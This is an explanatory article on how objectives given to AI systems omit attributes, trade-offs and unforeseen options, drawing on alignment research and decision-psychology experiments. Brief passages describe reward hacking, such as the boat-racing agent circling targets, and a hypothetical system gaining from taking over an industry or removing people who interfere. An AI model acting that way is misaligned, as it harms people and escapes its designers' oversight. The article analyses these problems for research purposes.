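# Specifying objectives for AI systems when designers cannot list all the trade-offs

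## What an objective leaves out

An AI system's objective is whatever its designers tell or train it to achieve. It can be a formula, a score, a list of marking criteria or a request in ordinary words. It has to convey what matters and how much each thing matters relative to the others, but people can rarely set all of that down in advance. Research on this problem draws on computer science, economics, law and psychology. It covers what people leave out and what designers should do, knowing that something will be missing.

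Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car to reach the airport as fast as possible. The instruction leaves out limits on speed and acceleration, traffic rules, and the passengers' survival. A human taxi driver would take all of these into account without being told, but a system that scores its options only by journey time would not.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) describes the general problem in *Of myths and moonshine*. A system that optimises a function of n variables searches for the settings with the best score. If the score depends on only k of those variables, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and people who care about one of them may find the result highly undesirable. For example, suppose a car's only objective is to minimise travel time. A 40-kilometre trip takes 20 minutes at a steady 120 km/h, 15 at 160 km/h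 and 12 at 200 km/h. Each increase in speed improves the score, and the objective has no term for the drawbacks of going faster, so the best-scoring speed is the car's mechanical limit.

Russell wrote "often", and the qualification matters. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, takes the case of a system that makes widgets. With the aim of making as many as possible, the system gains from taking over the whole industry. With the aim of making 15, an ordinary number, it could apparently just do its job. But output fluctuates in an uncertain world. If v is the number of widgets and the score is −(v − 15)², the expected score is

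E[−(v − 15)²] = −Var(v) − (E[v] − 15)²

The last term is zero once output averages 15, but the variance remains, and the system can still improve its score by making it unusually low, for instance by building spare capacity, controlling its suppliers or removing people who might interfere. Similarly, a car told to arrive at exactly three o'clock has no reason to speed but has some reason to clear the road of other traffic. This argument is about incentives, which matter only where a system has the means to act on them.

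### Why nobody notices at the time

In familiar settings, an objective that leaves out some of what people want usually still ranks outcomes much as they would. Sometimes the stated aim is correlated with the unstated one. A nurse can learn a good deal from a patient's heartbeat about whether the patient is alive and well, although the heartbeat is not what anyone ultimately wants. In other cases, the unstated aim hardly varies. Drivers on ordinary airport runs do not kill their passengers to save time, so passengers survive fast and slow trips alike, and a score based on journey time ranks the trips much as the passengers would. A designer who checked the score against records of such trips would find nothing wrong with it.

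The connection between scoring well on an objective and giving people what they value weakens when the setting changes or the search widens. Optimisation pressure is how hard and how widely a system searches for options that score well on its objective. A car told to minimise travel time exerts little pressure if it only chooses among three normal routes. If it can also drive on pavements, run red lights and push its tyres to their limits, it exerts more and finds options that save time by sacrificing something the passenger values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that under certain conditions this loss can be arbitrarily large.

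### Three gaps

An attribute is a feature of an outcome that people care about, such as cost, safety or fairness. An omitted attribute is one that the objective leaves out. In an everyday example from an essay on the politics blog Duck of Minerva, a person sends an AI assistant to the pharmacy to collect some medicine. The person wants the assistant to pay for the medicine, wait its turn in the queue and obey traffic laws on the way, but would not think to mention any of this. These are unstated constraints, which are limits on acceptable action that the person giving a task takes for granted.

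Even a complete list of what someone wants can leave out the trade-offs, meaning how much of one attribute they would give up for more of another. Suppose someone looking for a flat tells a letting agent that she wants a low rent and a short commute. The agent finds two flats, one of which costs £150 a month more but is 20 minutes closer to her work. The agent cannot choose for her because she has never decided how much extra rent she would pay for a shorter commute. She may not know this herself until she has both flats to compare.

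An objective can also leave out options that nobody imagined. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an essay about a machine that grants wishes literally, considers the request to get one's mother out of a burning building. Blowing up the building would get her out. The request sounds safe because people do not consider plans they would rate as terrible. A novel solution is an option that neither the designer nor the evaluator had considered when the designer set the objective, and it can be brilliant or disastrous.

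In practice, the gaps contribute to one another. The son or daughter outside the burning building cares about the mother's survival above everything, but leaves it out of the objective because she survives in every successful rescue that comes to mind. What people think to list depends on their comparison set, which is the options they have in mind or in view when they judge one of them. Experiments confirm that people omit objectives they later recognise as important. The gaps still need separate repairs. Adding "comfort" to the car's objective does not settle how many minutes a smooth ride is worth. If the flat-hunter settles on a price by comparing ordinary flats, the agent may learn little from it about what she would pay for a room above her office.

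Carelessness explains only some of these omissions. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares objectives to contracts, which economists and lawyers have long regarded as incomplete. If a contract says only that 100 pounds of peas will be delivered next Tuesday for $200, it leaves out exceptions that the parties probably intend, such as not requiring delivery after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or payment for rotten peas. People who draft contracts leave out terms because they cannot think of every contingency, because working through unlikely ones takes effort, and because no court could verify some terms. Designers of AI systems omit things for similar reasons. Their foresight is limited, engineering is costly, and no known training method can convey some of their aims. Some designers also omit things on purpose and plan to revise the objective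 when they know more. The paper concludes that misspecified objectives are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers need to plan for them.

### How designers give objectives today

A proxy objective is the objective a designer gives a system to stand in for everything the designer cares about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, the designers include revenue and engagement quality in the proxy and leave out diversity and well-being.

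In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, the proxy is a reward, a number that scores what the system does. The oldest way to set the reward is to write the scoring rule by hand. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing video game. The system scored highly by circling the targets and never finished the race. Written rules work best where a program can check the answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) cites exact matching for mathematics and unit tests (small programs that check other programs) for code, and notes that the method depends on a verifiable right answer.

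When no such answer exists, developers can ask people to compare outputs and say which they prefer. People can do this without listing any attributes. The developers use the judgements to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would score an output, and use its score as the reward. But people judge only the outputs they see, so the reward model has to extrapolate to the rest.

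A rubric explicitly lists the properties that count towards the reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method in which each prompt comes with criteria that have positive weights for desirable properties and negative weights for undesirable ones. A language model decides whether each criterion holds for a given answer. The reward is the absolute weight of the desirable properties present plus that of the undesirable ones absent, divided by the total absolute weight. Suppose a rubric for medical advice gives +5 for naming the warning signs, +3 for explaining the dose and −2 for promoting a brand. An answer that names the signs, omits the dose and promotes nothing scores (5 + 2)/10, or 0.7. The weights determine how much each property counts relative to the others, and any attribute missing from the rubric has a weight of zero. Developers also combine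 rubrics with checkable answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, describes rubrics that penalise spurious steps in mathematical reasoning that checking only the final answer would miss.

Some developers write down principles for their models. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new "constitution" that describes the values the company wants its model Claude to have and gives reasons for them. Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses the document directly in training, including to produce synthetic data and rank responses. Anthropic cautions that Claude's outputs may not always match the document.

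Finally, users set objectives whenever they instruct an agent, a system that carries out tasks in many steps with software tools. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) divides a full instruction into a goal (the final state and what to deliver), a context (the inputs and the working environment) and constraints (which actions the agent may take, whose approval it needs and what it must preserve). Users may lack the time or knowledge to supply all three. A task is underspecified when part of the instruction is missing or open to several readings. For example, a request for "a suitable summary" of a file is ambiguous if the user wants a line count, and a request that names the file without saying what to deliver is missing part of the goal.

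### From Midas to side effects

The worry is much older than AI. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and starved because his food turned to gold too. Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, applied such stories to machines, including W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener's own example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. He argued that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

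*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the problem its technical name, "negative side effects". The paper describes a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room, which would probably knock over a vase in its path. A designer who foresees the accident can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but there are too many things like the vase to penalise each one. An objective that covers only one part of the environment implicitly gives the rest no weight, and the system may then cause major disruption for a tiny advantage in its task. The paper distinguishes these side effects from "reward hacking", in which a system uses a trick to satisfy the literal wording of its objective, as the racing boat did.

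### Four views of what to do

Researchers disagree about how a designer should respond, and their proposals fall into four groups.

- Write a fuller objective. Better elicitation, meaning procedures for drawing out of people what they want and how they weigh it, would bring more attributes and prices to light, and the designer would keep revising the objective as results came in.
- Treat the stated objective as a clue to an unstated one. The system would remain uncertain about what people want and would read its instructions as evidence, most reliable for the situations the designer had in mind.
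- Limit how far the system optimises, for instance by penalising large changes to its surroundings. Taylor (2016) gives the example of a request to cure Parkinson's disease "without doing anything drastic", and warns that simple attempts to formalise the phrase usually reward unintended behaviour.
- Rely on the system to understand what nobody said. Law and custom supply the missing terms of the pea contract, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI that could fill the gaps in its objective from the same sources.

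Much of the disagreement is about facts. The case for a fuller objective depends on whether people can name most of what matters to them when asked in the right way. Limits are easier to justify the more damage a single omitted attribute does under heavy optimisation, and harder to justify the more useful work they prevent. Trust in the system's own understanding depends on whether current agents follow unstated constraints, including in tasks unlike those they trained on. Novel solutions are difficult for all four views because lists, clues, limits and common sense all come from experience with older options. It is an open question who could judge a new one well.

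## What people fail to list when they compare options

The most direct way to fill gaps in an objective is to ask people what they care about before writing it. How well this works depends on how much they can report. Psychologists and decision analysts, who study how to structure difficult choices, have tested how much people can report when they know the subject and have a stake in the decision.

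### Attributes people recognise but do not list

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to imagine choosing an MBA programme. The students first wrote down everything relevant to the choice, on a page with 19 blank lines. They then read a master list of 28 items, such as personal growth potential, the availability of electives and geographic location, and ticked each one that mattered to them. Next they matched their own entries to the items they had ticked, and one broad entry could match several items. Finally, they ranked their ten most important items.

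The paper calls these attributes objectives. A ticked item with no match on the student's own page is one the student had omitted.

Of the 84 students, 62 completed the task correctly. On average they wrote 7.4 entries and ticked 13.6 items. They had listed 6.0 of the ticked items themselves and recognised the other 7.6 only on seeing them. They had listed a larger share of the items that mattered most to them, on average more than three of the five they ranked highest. Even so, 71% had missed at least one of their top five, and 10% had missed the item they ranked first.

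The students do not seem to have missed attributes out of laziness. If some had stopped writing too soon, those who listed the fewest attributes should have recognised the most new ones afterwards. Bond and colleagues found instead that students who listed more also recognised slightly more new ones, though the correlation (r = 0.18) was too small to be statistically significant.

Students who rank items minutes after matching them can remember which ones they had thought of, and may favour those to look competent. In a second study, executive MBA students therefore ranked their top ten a week later. The 70 students with usable answers had ticked 14.3 items on average from a list of 31, and had left 7.7 of those off their own lists. This time 79% had missed at least one of their top five, and 35% had missed the most important one. The omitted items in the top ten had an average rank of 5.8,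 compared with 5.1 for the listed ones, where 1 is the highest rank.

Both groups were looking back on a decision they had already made. The third study instead recruited first-year MBA students who were still interviewing for summer internships. The researchers gave them a week to think about what they wanted, reminded them halfway through, and encouraged them to consult other people. The 28 who finished ticked an average of 14.8 items, 7.9 of which they had left off their own lists. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the importance of the omitted items at 6.8 on average and the listed ones at 7.4. The week of reflection apparently did little to make their lists more complete.

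### Whether the master list suggests the answers

Bond and colleagues doubt that the long list of sensible items led people to tick things they did not really want. They argue that the participants were anonymous, and that people who ticked items only to look thorough would be unlikely to rate them as important. The third study also included two items for comparison. The chance to mentor other employees, which no participant had mentioned and which was not on the master list, received an average rating of 2.9. Improving one's communication skills, which only five participants had ticked, averaged 4.7. Both ratings are well below the 6.8 for omitted items.

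These comparisons show that participants read the items and did not rate everything highly. They are weaker evidence against suggestion, because most participants had ticked neither item and would naturally rate both below things they had ticked. Better evidence is that omitted and listed attributes differed only slightly, and that many omitted attributes still ranked near the top a week later.

A student who rates an item highly may not have wanted it before seeing it on the page. A person might read "provides a structured program for learning and training" and only then start to care about it. The result for someone designing an AI system is much the same either way, because a list written beforehand would leave out an attribute that the person later uses to judge the outcome.

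The share of omitted attributes, a little over half in all three studies, also depends on how finely the master list divides people's concerns. The internship list has separate items for enhancing a résumé and for becoming more attractive to full-time employers. A student who wrote "help me get a good job" and matched it to only one of these would appear to have forgotten the other. Matching could also hide omissions, as when one participant matched "provides an enjoyable environment" to making good networking contacts. Bond and colleagues believe that lenient matching made the students' own lists look more complete than they were.

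The studies also count means and ends alike. A student may want more knowledge only because it leads to a higher salary. If salary is on the list, leaving out knowledge does little harm, since a good measure of the end already covers the means. A designer therefore cannot tell from the counts alone which omissions are harmless and which matter a great deal.

### Twelve executives

Keeney had earlier found a similar pattern in a company. In 1995 he began helping Seagate Technology, a disc drive manufacturer, to set out the aims of a new software business built from about a dozen acquired firms. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each. He first asked about their hopes and plans for the business, then about groups they had said little about, such as customers, shareholders and society. Afterwards he sent each executive a written list of their answers and invited changes and additions.

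The 12 executives' combined answers contained 39 specific aims. The average executive named 14 of them, or 36%, and only one named more than half. The two most common aims, building integrated software and sustaining growth, each appeared in nine executives' answers.

The executives agreed as a group that the combined list represented what the business wanted to achieve. This is weaker evidence than the students' ticks, because people can endorse a company's list without personally caring about each entry, and a finance director may leave product standards to someone else. But the executives were motivated, knew their business and had an expert interviewer to prompt them, and their individual lists still had large gaps.

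### Alternatives and causes that do not come to mind

People also think of too few options. The first study in *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (Siebert and Keeney, 2015) examined important personal decisions in which the full range of good alternatives was not obvious. Participants identified fewer than half of their alternatives, and the ones they missed were on average as good as the ones they found.

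The second finding makes the first more serious, because a short list would do little harm if people thought of their best options first. If someone thinks of only four out of ten possible options, and an option's quality doesn't affect whether it comes to mind, there is a 60% chance that they missed the best one. A designer who sets trade-offs with only those four options in mind may learn nothing about the attributes that distinguish the other six.

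*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) reports a related experiment on how people read a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. The tree in the experiment was for a car that fails to start. One group of experienced mechanics saw the full tree, which had seven main branches: the battery charge, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". They imagined 100 cases in which a car would not start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. A second group of mechanics made the same estimates from a tree that lacked three of these branches.

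The causes removed from the tree still occur, so the second group should have moved those failures to "all other problems". People who see a pruned tree move only some of them. Suppose that on the full tree the three removed branches account for 40 failures in 100 and "all other problems" accounts for 5. On the pruned tree, "all other problems" should then receive 45. If people give it 15, they have spread the other 30 failures over the causes still listed.

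In *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for why people underestimate the likelihood of causes omitted from a fault tree. The first is availability, meaning that people underestimate causes that do not come readily to mind. The second is ambiguity, since readers may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to and assign it to a visible one. The third is credibility, since readers may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important. The experiment found that availability broadly threatens such estimates and that ambiguity adds to the problem in some cases.

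A common precaution against an incomplete rubric is to add a criterion such as "any other serious problem". If evaluators behave like the readers of pruned fault trees, they will give that criterion too little weight unless they are reminded what it covers.

### What else the money could buy

The opportunity cost of a purchase is the value of whatever else the buyer could have done with the money. Economists often assume that people take it into account. Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues (2009), in *Opportunity Cost Neglect*, tested this assumption by reminding some buyers that they could spend the money on other things. In one experiment, 150 students considered buying a DVD for $14.99. Half saw the alternative described as "Not buy this entertaining video", and the other half saw it described as keeping the $14.99 for other purchases. The two descriptions mean the same thing, but 75% of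 the first group would buy the DVD, compared with 55% of the second.

In most of the later experiments, participants chose between a cheaper and a more expensive product, and some read a reminder that the cheaper one would leave them with a stated amount of cash. In the phone experiment, the reminder was a separate task in which people listed other things they would like to buy for about $20. The table shows the share of people who chose the option that left them with more money.

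| Choice | Participants | No reminder | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining a DVD | 150 students | 25% | 45% |
| Cheaper of two iPods | 94 buyers in an online survey | 37% | 73% |
| Cheaper of two mugs, with real money | 88 students | 40% | 60% |
| Cheaper of two stereos | 110 MBA students, in three groups | 59% | 82% |
| Cheaper of two stereos, deciding at once | Part of a sample of 235 students | 66% | 87% |
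| Cheaper of two stereos, after listing pros and cons | The rest of the same sample | 70% | 86% |
| Cheaper of two phones | 150 students | 30% | 47% |

People seem to have responded to the thought of having money left over, rather than to the price difference itself. Frederick and colleagues tested this with the third group of MBA students, who read that the better stereo meant they would "spend $300 more". That wording also isolates the $300, but it specifies what the money is for. Only 51% of this group chose the cheaper stereo, which was not significantly different from the 59% with no reminder.

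The lists of pros and cons give more direct evidence. Only 13% of the people who wrote them without a reminder mentioned anything else they could buy, compared with 30% of those who were reminded. The reminder made a difference even though everyone had to write a list, much as the internship students' lists were still incomplete after a week of thinking. People seem to put their effort into the considerations they already have in mind.

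Some of these results are only just statistically significant, including the one with real money, and most of the choices were hypothetical. The effect also varied with people's spending habits. In an online sample of 300, the reminder raised the cheaper stereo's share from 41% to 87% among people who described themselves as free spenders. Among self-described tightwads, it rose from 65% to 80%, a change that chance could explain. Tightwads may already think about what else their money could buy.

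Frederick and colleagues suggested that very poor people might also consider opportunity costs without being reminded, because a tight budget forces them to give up one thing for another. Plantinga (2015) reported five experiments on this in a conference poster. Reminders of opportunity costs influenced poor participants as much as rich ones, which suggests that scarcity alone does not bring these costs to mind.

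It also matters which alternative people think of. In a further experiment, the reminder about $300 had much less effect when it came with an unattractive example of how to spend the money, a weekend in Des Moines, Iowa. And no one could consider every alternative. In an anecdote from the paper, a friend asked a man whether a $3 chocolate truffle had been worth the money. He thought of six Snickers bars, a newspaper, a better glass of wine with dinner and savings towards a bigger apartment, and finally said he did not know.

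These results complicate any attempt to ask people for their trade-offs. The flat-hunter who says a shorter commute is worth £150 a month may not have thought about what else £150 would buy. The flat-hunter may give a lower figure if the agent mentions a gym membership and a weekend away, even though neither flat has changed.

### Options judged alone and side by side

Seeing two options together can also change which one people prefer. The psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the intact one, while people who saw both offered more for the larger one.

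Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so the number doesn't help much when they see only one dictionary. A torn cover, though, is plainly a defect even with nothing to compare it to. When people see the two books side by side, the number of entries becomes meaningful because they can see that one has twice as many as the other.

The same difference may affect the human judgements that developers collect. People who score one answer at a time may give too little weight to qualities that are hard to judge in isolation, such as thoroughness. If they compare two answers instead, they will see that one covers more ground, but they may give too much weight to a difference that a user with only one answer would never notice. A side-by-side comparison therefore doesn't necessarily better reflect what people will care about later. The owner of the torn dictionary,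 for example, will see its cover at every use and may never need the extra entries.

Gambles produce a similar reversal. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) discusses a 19% chance of winning $23.50 and a 94% chance of winning $4.75, each worth about $4.47 on average. Most people take the likely small prize when they choose between the two, but when people price each gamble separately, they tend to price the unlikely large prize higher.

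Shubatt and Yang attribute this to the difficulty of comparing a risky gamble with a sum of money. People who are unsure of a gamble's value tend to settle on a price near the middle of the plausible range. For the large prize, the range runs from nothing to $23.50, so its middle is far above $4.47. For the small prize, the range stops at $4.75, so its middle is about $2.40. But a 94% chance of $4.75 is also very close to having $4.75, so people can price it fairly accurately. If this explanation is right, the result should change when people state a gamble's value in something other than money. Shubatt and Yang had people state it as a chance of winning a fixed prize, and the overall reversal disappeared.

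An option that nobody chooses can still affect the choice among the others. Suppose the flat-hunter cannot decide between the cheap flat and the one closer to work. The agent then shows her a third flat, as close to work as the second but with a higher rent. She can easily see that the second flat beats the third, but it is much harder to see how the first compares with either, so the second may now look like the better choice. Researchers call the third flat a decoy, and experiments have repeatedly found that decoys change people's choices. An agent who inferred from her decision how much she values a shorter commute would get a different answer depending on which flats she had seen.

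### Why some comparisons are hard

The model that Shubatt and Yang propose for these effects starts from the idea that a comparison is difficult when it requires large trade-offs. Suppose each option x has attributes x₁, x₂ and so on, and that each attribute has a weight β that reflects how much it matters. The value of the option is the weighted sum U(x) = Σ βₖxₖ. The ease of comparing x with y depends on the ratio

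R = |U(x) − U(y)| / Σ |βₖ(xₖ − yₖ)|

The numerator of R is the overall difference in value between the two options, after advantages and disadvantages cancel out. The denominator is the sum of the sizes of all the differences, with no cancelling. If one option is at least as good as the other on every attribute, nothing cancels and R is 1. If large advantages almost balance large disadvantages, R is close to 0.

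In the model, a person choosing between two options has a noisy impression of which is better. They pick the better one with probability Φ(√τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and τ rises with R. This probability is one half when τ is zero and approaches one as τ grows.

Shubatt and Yang illustrate the idea with phone plans. Plan A costs $10.95 a month plus $4.45 per gigabyte of data, plan B costs $11 plus $3.45, and plan C costs $32 plus $1.60. A customer who uses 20 gigabytes a month would pay $99.95 on plan A, $80 on plan B and $64 on plan C. Compared with plan A, plan B costs 5 cents more in fixed fees and $20 less for data, so R is 19.95/20.05, or about 0.995. Plan C costs $21.05 more in fixed fees and $57 less for data, so R is 35.95/78.05, or about 0.46. Plan C saves her more than plan B does, but its advantage over plan A is harder to see.

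Comparisons also become easier when the same overall difference is spread over fewer attributes. In another example, three attributes each have a weight of 1. An option that scores (10, 7, 9) is better overall than one that scores (3, 15, 5) by 3 points, but the differences on each attribute are 7, 8 and 4, so R is 3/19, or 0.16. If the first option instead scores (3, 14, 9), it is still 3 points better, but the differences are 0, 1 and 4, so R rises to 3/5, or 0.6.

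To test the model, Shubatt and Yang paid people to choose phone plans with two to four kinds of charge for an imaginary customer. The participants knew how much data the customer used, and their bonus depended on how much money they saved. Each made 50 choices, some of them repeated. When R was close to 1, people contradicted their earlier choice about 5% of the time. At the lowest values of R, they did so more than four times as often. They were also slower, less confident and more often wrong. These patterns held after the researchers controlled for the difference in cost between the plans.

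The participants knew exactly what each charge was worth to the customer, so uncertainty about what she wanted cannot explain their mistakes. They had trouble adding up the advantages and disadvantages. A computer can do this accurately once it has the weights, which is an argument for giving a system an explicit formula, but someone has to supply those weights. If designers infer them from people's choices between pairs of options, the data will be noisiest where the trade-offs are largest.

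### From personal choices to engineering teams

In all these experiments, people could use information once it was in front of them. They recognised attributes they had not recalled, and a few words about leftover cash changed their decisions. They gave little weight to anything they were not shown, even when they had time to think.

An incomplete list matters more when it becomes an AI system's objective than when it only guides someone's own choice. A student who forgets to list location can still notice, on visiting a business school, that it is far from her family. A system that ranks schools only by her list will not correct the omission. Bond and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that incomplete lists lead people to worse decisions. Perhaps people often catch their omissions before they commit. That would be reassuring about personal decisions, but much less so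 about objectives that a system pursues without showing anyone the options.

None of the experiments involved engineers writing an objective for an AI system, so applying the results to engineers is an inference. Engineers may do better because of their expertise. *Can Novices Create Alternatives of the Same Quality as Experts?* (Siebert, 2016) found that people's ability to create alternatives was affected by experience and by being prompted with their own objectives. But the executives at Seagate were experts too, and they had an interviewer to prompt them.

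The Seagate figures are more encouraging for engineers who work in teams. Each of the twelve executives named only about a third of the aims, but all of them accepted the combined list. Only three of the 39 aims came from just one executive each, so a thirteenth interview with a similar person would probably have added little. If Keeney had interviewed six of the twelve, chosen at random, each of those three aims would have had only an even chance of appearing. The executives also included former owners of several firms. Colleagues with the same training and experience of a product would probably name more of the same aims, so adding people to their team would fill fewer gaps.

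Engineering teams have incident reports, complaints and test results, which the students lacked. These work a little like a master list, because they remind people of attributes they forgot. They are most useful for products similar to earlier ones.

The students, however, only had to report what they wanted for themselves, while a team designing a system for the public has to list what other people want, including people who will never use it. Being a good corporate citizen was one of three aims that only one of the twelve Seagate executives named. It was the only aim on the list that concerned society at large, although Keeney's interviews covered that topic.

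## Writing a fuller objective

People recognise many of the attributes they forgot when they see them on a list. This suggests that designers can make an objective more complete simply by asking better questions before writing it, then revising it as complaints and test results show what it still lacks.

The strongest argument for this approach is that a system makes trade-offs whether or not anyone writes them down. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes how self-driving cars usually choose a path. The planner adds up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use, and engineers adjust the weights until the car behaves well in test scenarios. They do not present the weights as an ethical judgement about risk. If they asked passengers, pedestrians and regulators about the trade-offs and published the answers, anyone could see how much safety the car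 would give up to save a minute, and could object. Weights hidden in a trained model are much harder to inspect or to correct one at a time.

### Starting from what people want

Ralph Keeney, the decision analyst who interviewed the Seagate executives, recommends value-focused thinking, which means working out what you want to achieve before you look at options. Most people start with the options. *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) advises analysts to ask why each entry on a client's list of objectives matters. Someone looking for a flat who lists "near a station" might answer that she wants a short commute. The station is then only a means to a short commute, and an objective that scored both would count the same benefit twice. She might add that she wants her evenings free to cook for friends, and realise that she also cares about the kitchen.

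Multi-attribute utility theory turns the finished list into a number. Its simplest form is

U(x) = Σ wₖsₖ(x)

where sₖ(x) is option x's score on attribute k, from 0 for the worst level under consideration to 1 for the best, and wₖ is the attribute's weight. The weights add up to 1.

To set the weights, the analyst asks the flat-hunter to imagine a flat with the worst level of every attribute and say which attribute she would most like to swing from worst to best. That swing gets 100 points, and she rates the other swings against it. Dividing each swing's points by the total gives its weight. The analyst asks about swings rather than how important rent is because the importance of rent depends on how much rents vary. Even someone on a tight budget can ignore rent if all the rents are within £5 of each other.

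| Attribute | Worst level | Best level | Points for the swing | Weight | Cheap flat | Near flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commute | 50 minutes | 10 minutes | 100 | 0.5 | 40 minutes (0.25) | 20 minutes (0.75) |
| Monthly rent | £1,500 | £1,000 | 80 | 0.4 | £1,100 (0.8) | £1,250 (0.5) |
| Floor area | 30 m² | 50 m² | 20 | 0.1 | 46 m² (0.8) | 42 m² (0.6) |

The cheap flat scores 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.525. The near flat scores 0.635, so she should take it.

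The weights also imply prices that she can check. She gave 100 points to 40 minutes and 80 points to £500, so 20 minutes are worth 50 points, or £312.50 a month. If that sounds absurd to her, she can change the points.

Now suppose she visits the near flat at night and finds it is above a bar. She had forgotten about noise. On a scale from the noisiest flat to the quietest, the near flat scores 0.2 and the cheap one 0.9, and she gives the full swing 50 points. The total rises from 200 points to 250, so noise gets a weight of 0.2 and the other three weights shrink by a fifth. The cheap flat now scores 0.8 × 0.525 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.6, and the near flat scores 0.548. Adding the omitted attribute reverses the choice, although every number in the first calculation was right.

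She can see this without an exact weight for noise. The near flat led by 22 points out of 200, and the two flats differ by 0.7 on noise, so the cheap flat wins if the noise swing is worth more than about 31 points. Giving a forgotten attribute a rough weight can be much better than leaving it out, which gives it a weight of zero.

The formula works only if each attribute contributes the same amount whatever the levels of the others. It doesn't work if, for example, a balcony is worth a lot on a quiet street and nothing above a bar. Analysts can then add a term for the combination or redefine the attributes, but only if someone notices the problem.

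### What makes lists longer

Designers can only elicit weights for the attributes that people name. Bond and colleagues had found that people omit about half of the attributes they later call relevant. In a 2010 paper, they repeated the exercise with students choosing a poster and asked them why they had missed attributes. In 36% of the 78 usable answers, students said they had thought too little, and in 49% they said they had thought too narrowly, such as by getting stuck on a few features.

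The researchers also found signs of narrow thinking in their earlier data. They sorted each master list into four categories and compared how many items people had listed in each. The MBA students averaged 2.60 items in the category where they had listed the most, compared with 1.84 expected from an even spread. In the category where they had listed the fewest, they averaged 0.58, compared with 1.36. Part of this gap would appear even if people recalled items at random, because chance would leave some categories with more items than others.

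Three experiments then tested ways to help. In the first, 20 doctoral students listed what they wanted from a dissertation topic, then received a second page divided into categories such as "personal objectives after graduating". They listed 7.25 entries on average at first and added 4.5 on the second page. When they later saw a master list, they ticked an average of 21.9 items. Their first lists covered 9.6 of these and the category page added another 2.9, which left more than nine missing. The students rated the additions nearly as important as their original entries, at an average of 7.3 out of 9 compared with 7.7. But the second page also gave them a second chance to think, which might have helped even without the categories.

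The second experiment therefore gave MBA students only one attempt. Some started with a blank page, some with category names, and some with four examples: school reputation, core marketing quality, school ranking and faculty reputation. The categories lengthened the average list from 9.2 entries to 12.7 but did not make it more complete, since students with categories and students with a blank page both later recognised an average of 7.9 items they had missed. Those who saw examples missed more, 10.8 on average. Psychologists have found a similar effect in memory experiments, where seeing part of a list can make the rest harder to recall.

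In the third experiment, 295 MBA students listed what they wanted from an internship, then received one of six requests to add to the list. Five of the requests began with a warning that people usually list less than half of what matters to them, that the missing items are just as important, and that most people can find more with a little effort.

| Request | Average number added | Share who added anything |
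|---|---|---|
| Review the list and add anything missing | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, then add any more | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then add any more under four category names | 3.56 | 81% |

Simply asking people to check the list had almost no effect, and most of the improvement came from the warning. Higher targets led to more entries, and students rated the additions about as highly as their original entries. Once people had read the warning, category names had little effect beyond what chance could explain.

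A team writing an objective could use these techniques in an afternoon. Bond and colleagues suggest that people first write lists alone, then try to double their length, and only then talk to each other or consult a ready-made list. The evidence that this produces complete lists is weaker, because the main measure in the third experiment was how many entries people added, and the category names in the second experiment had produced longer lists with just as many omissions. Even after the successful requests, people found many more entries with the help of a master list of about 30 items.

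Bond and colleagues also say that a formal model rarely needs the whole list. In their illustration, a decision has 30 relevant attributes, but the analyst puts only five into the final calculation and uses others to invent options or screen out bad ones. That is sensible when a person reviews the winning option before acting on it. But a system that searches thousands of options with the five-attribute formula may find one that does terribly on the other 25.

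### Asking a language model for the list

A language model can produce a master list of objectives for almost any decision in seconds. Simon and Siebert, in *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, tested such lists for organisational and policy decisions. They found that most of the objectives were reasonable individually, but the sets as a whole were badly flawed. The sets left out important objectives, included inessential ones and repeated others. Some objectives could not be weighed separately because their value depended on others. The models also tended to list means alongside ends. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and Grok-2, according to *Our Approach to Learning*, a summary from Simon's school, the Kogod School of Business. Newer models have since replaced these and may do better.

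The flaws matter less if people use the output only as a reminder. They can ignore irrelevant entries and merge repeated ones, and a single good entry may be something they forgot. The experiment with examples suggests that people should write their own lists before reading the output.

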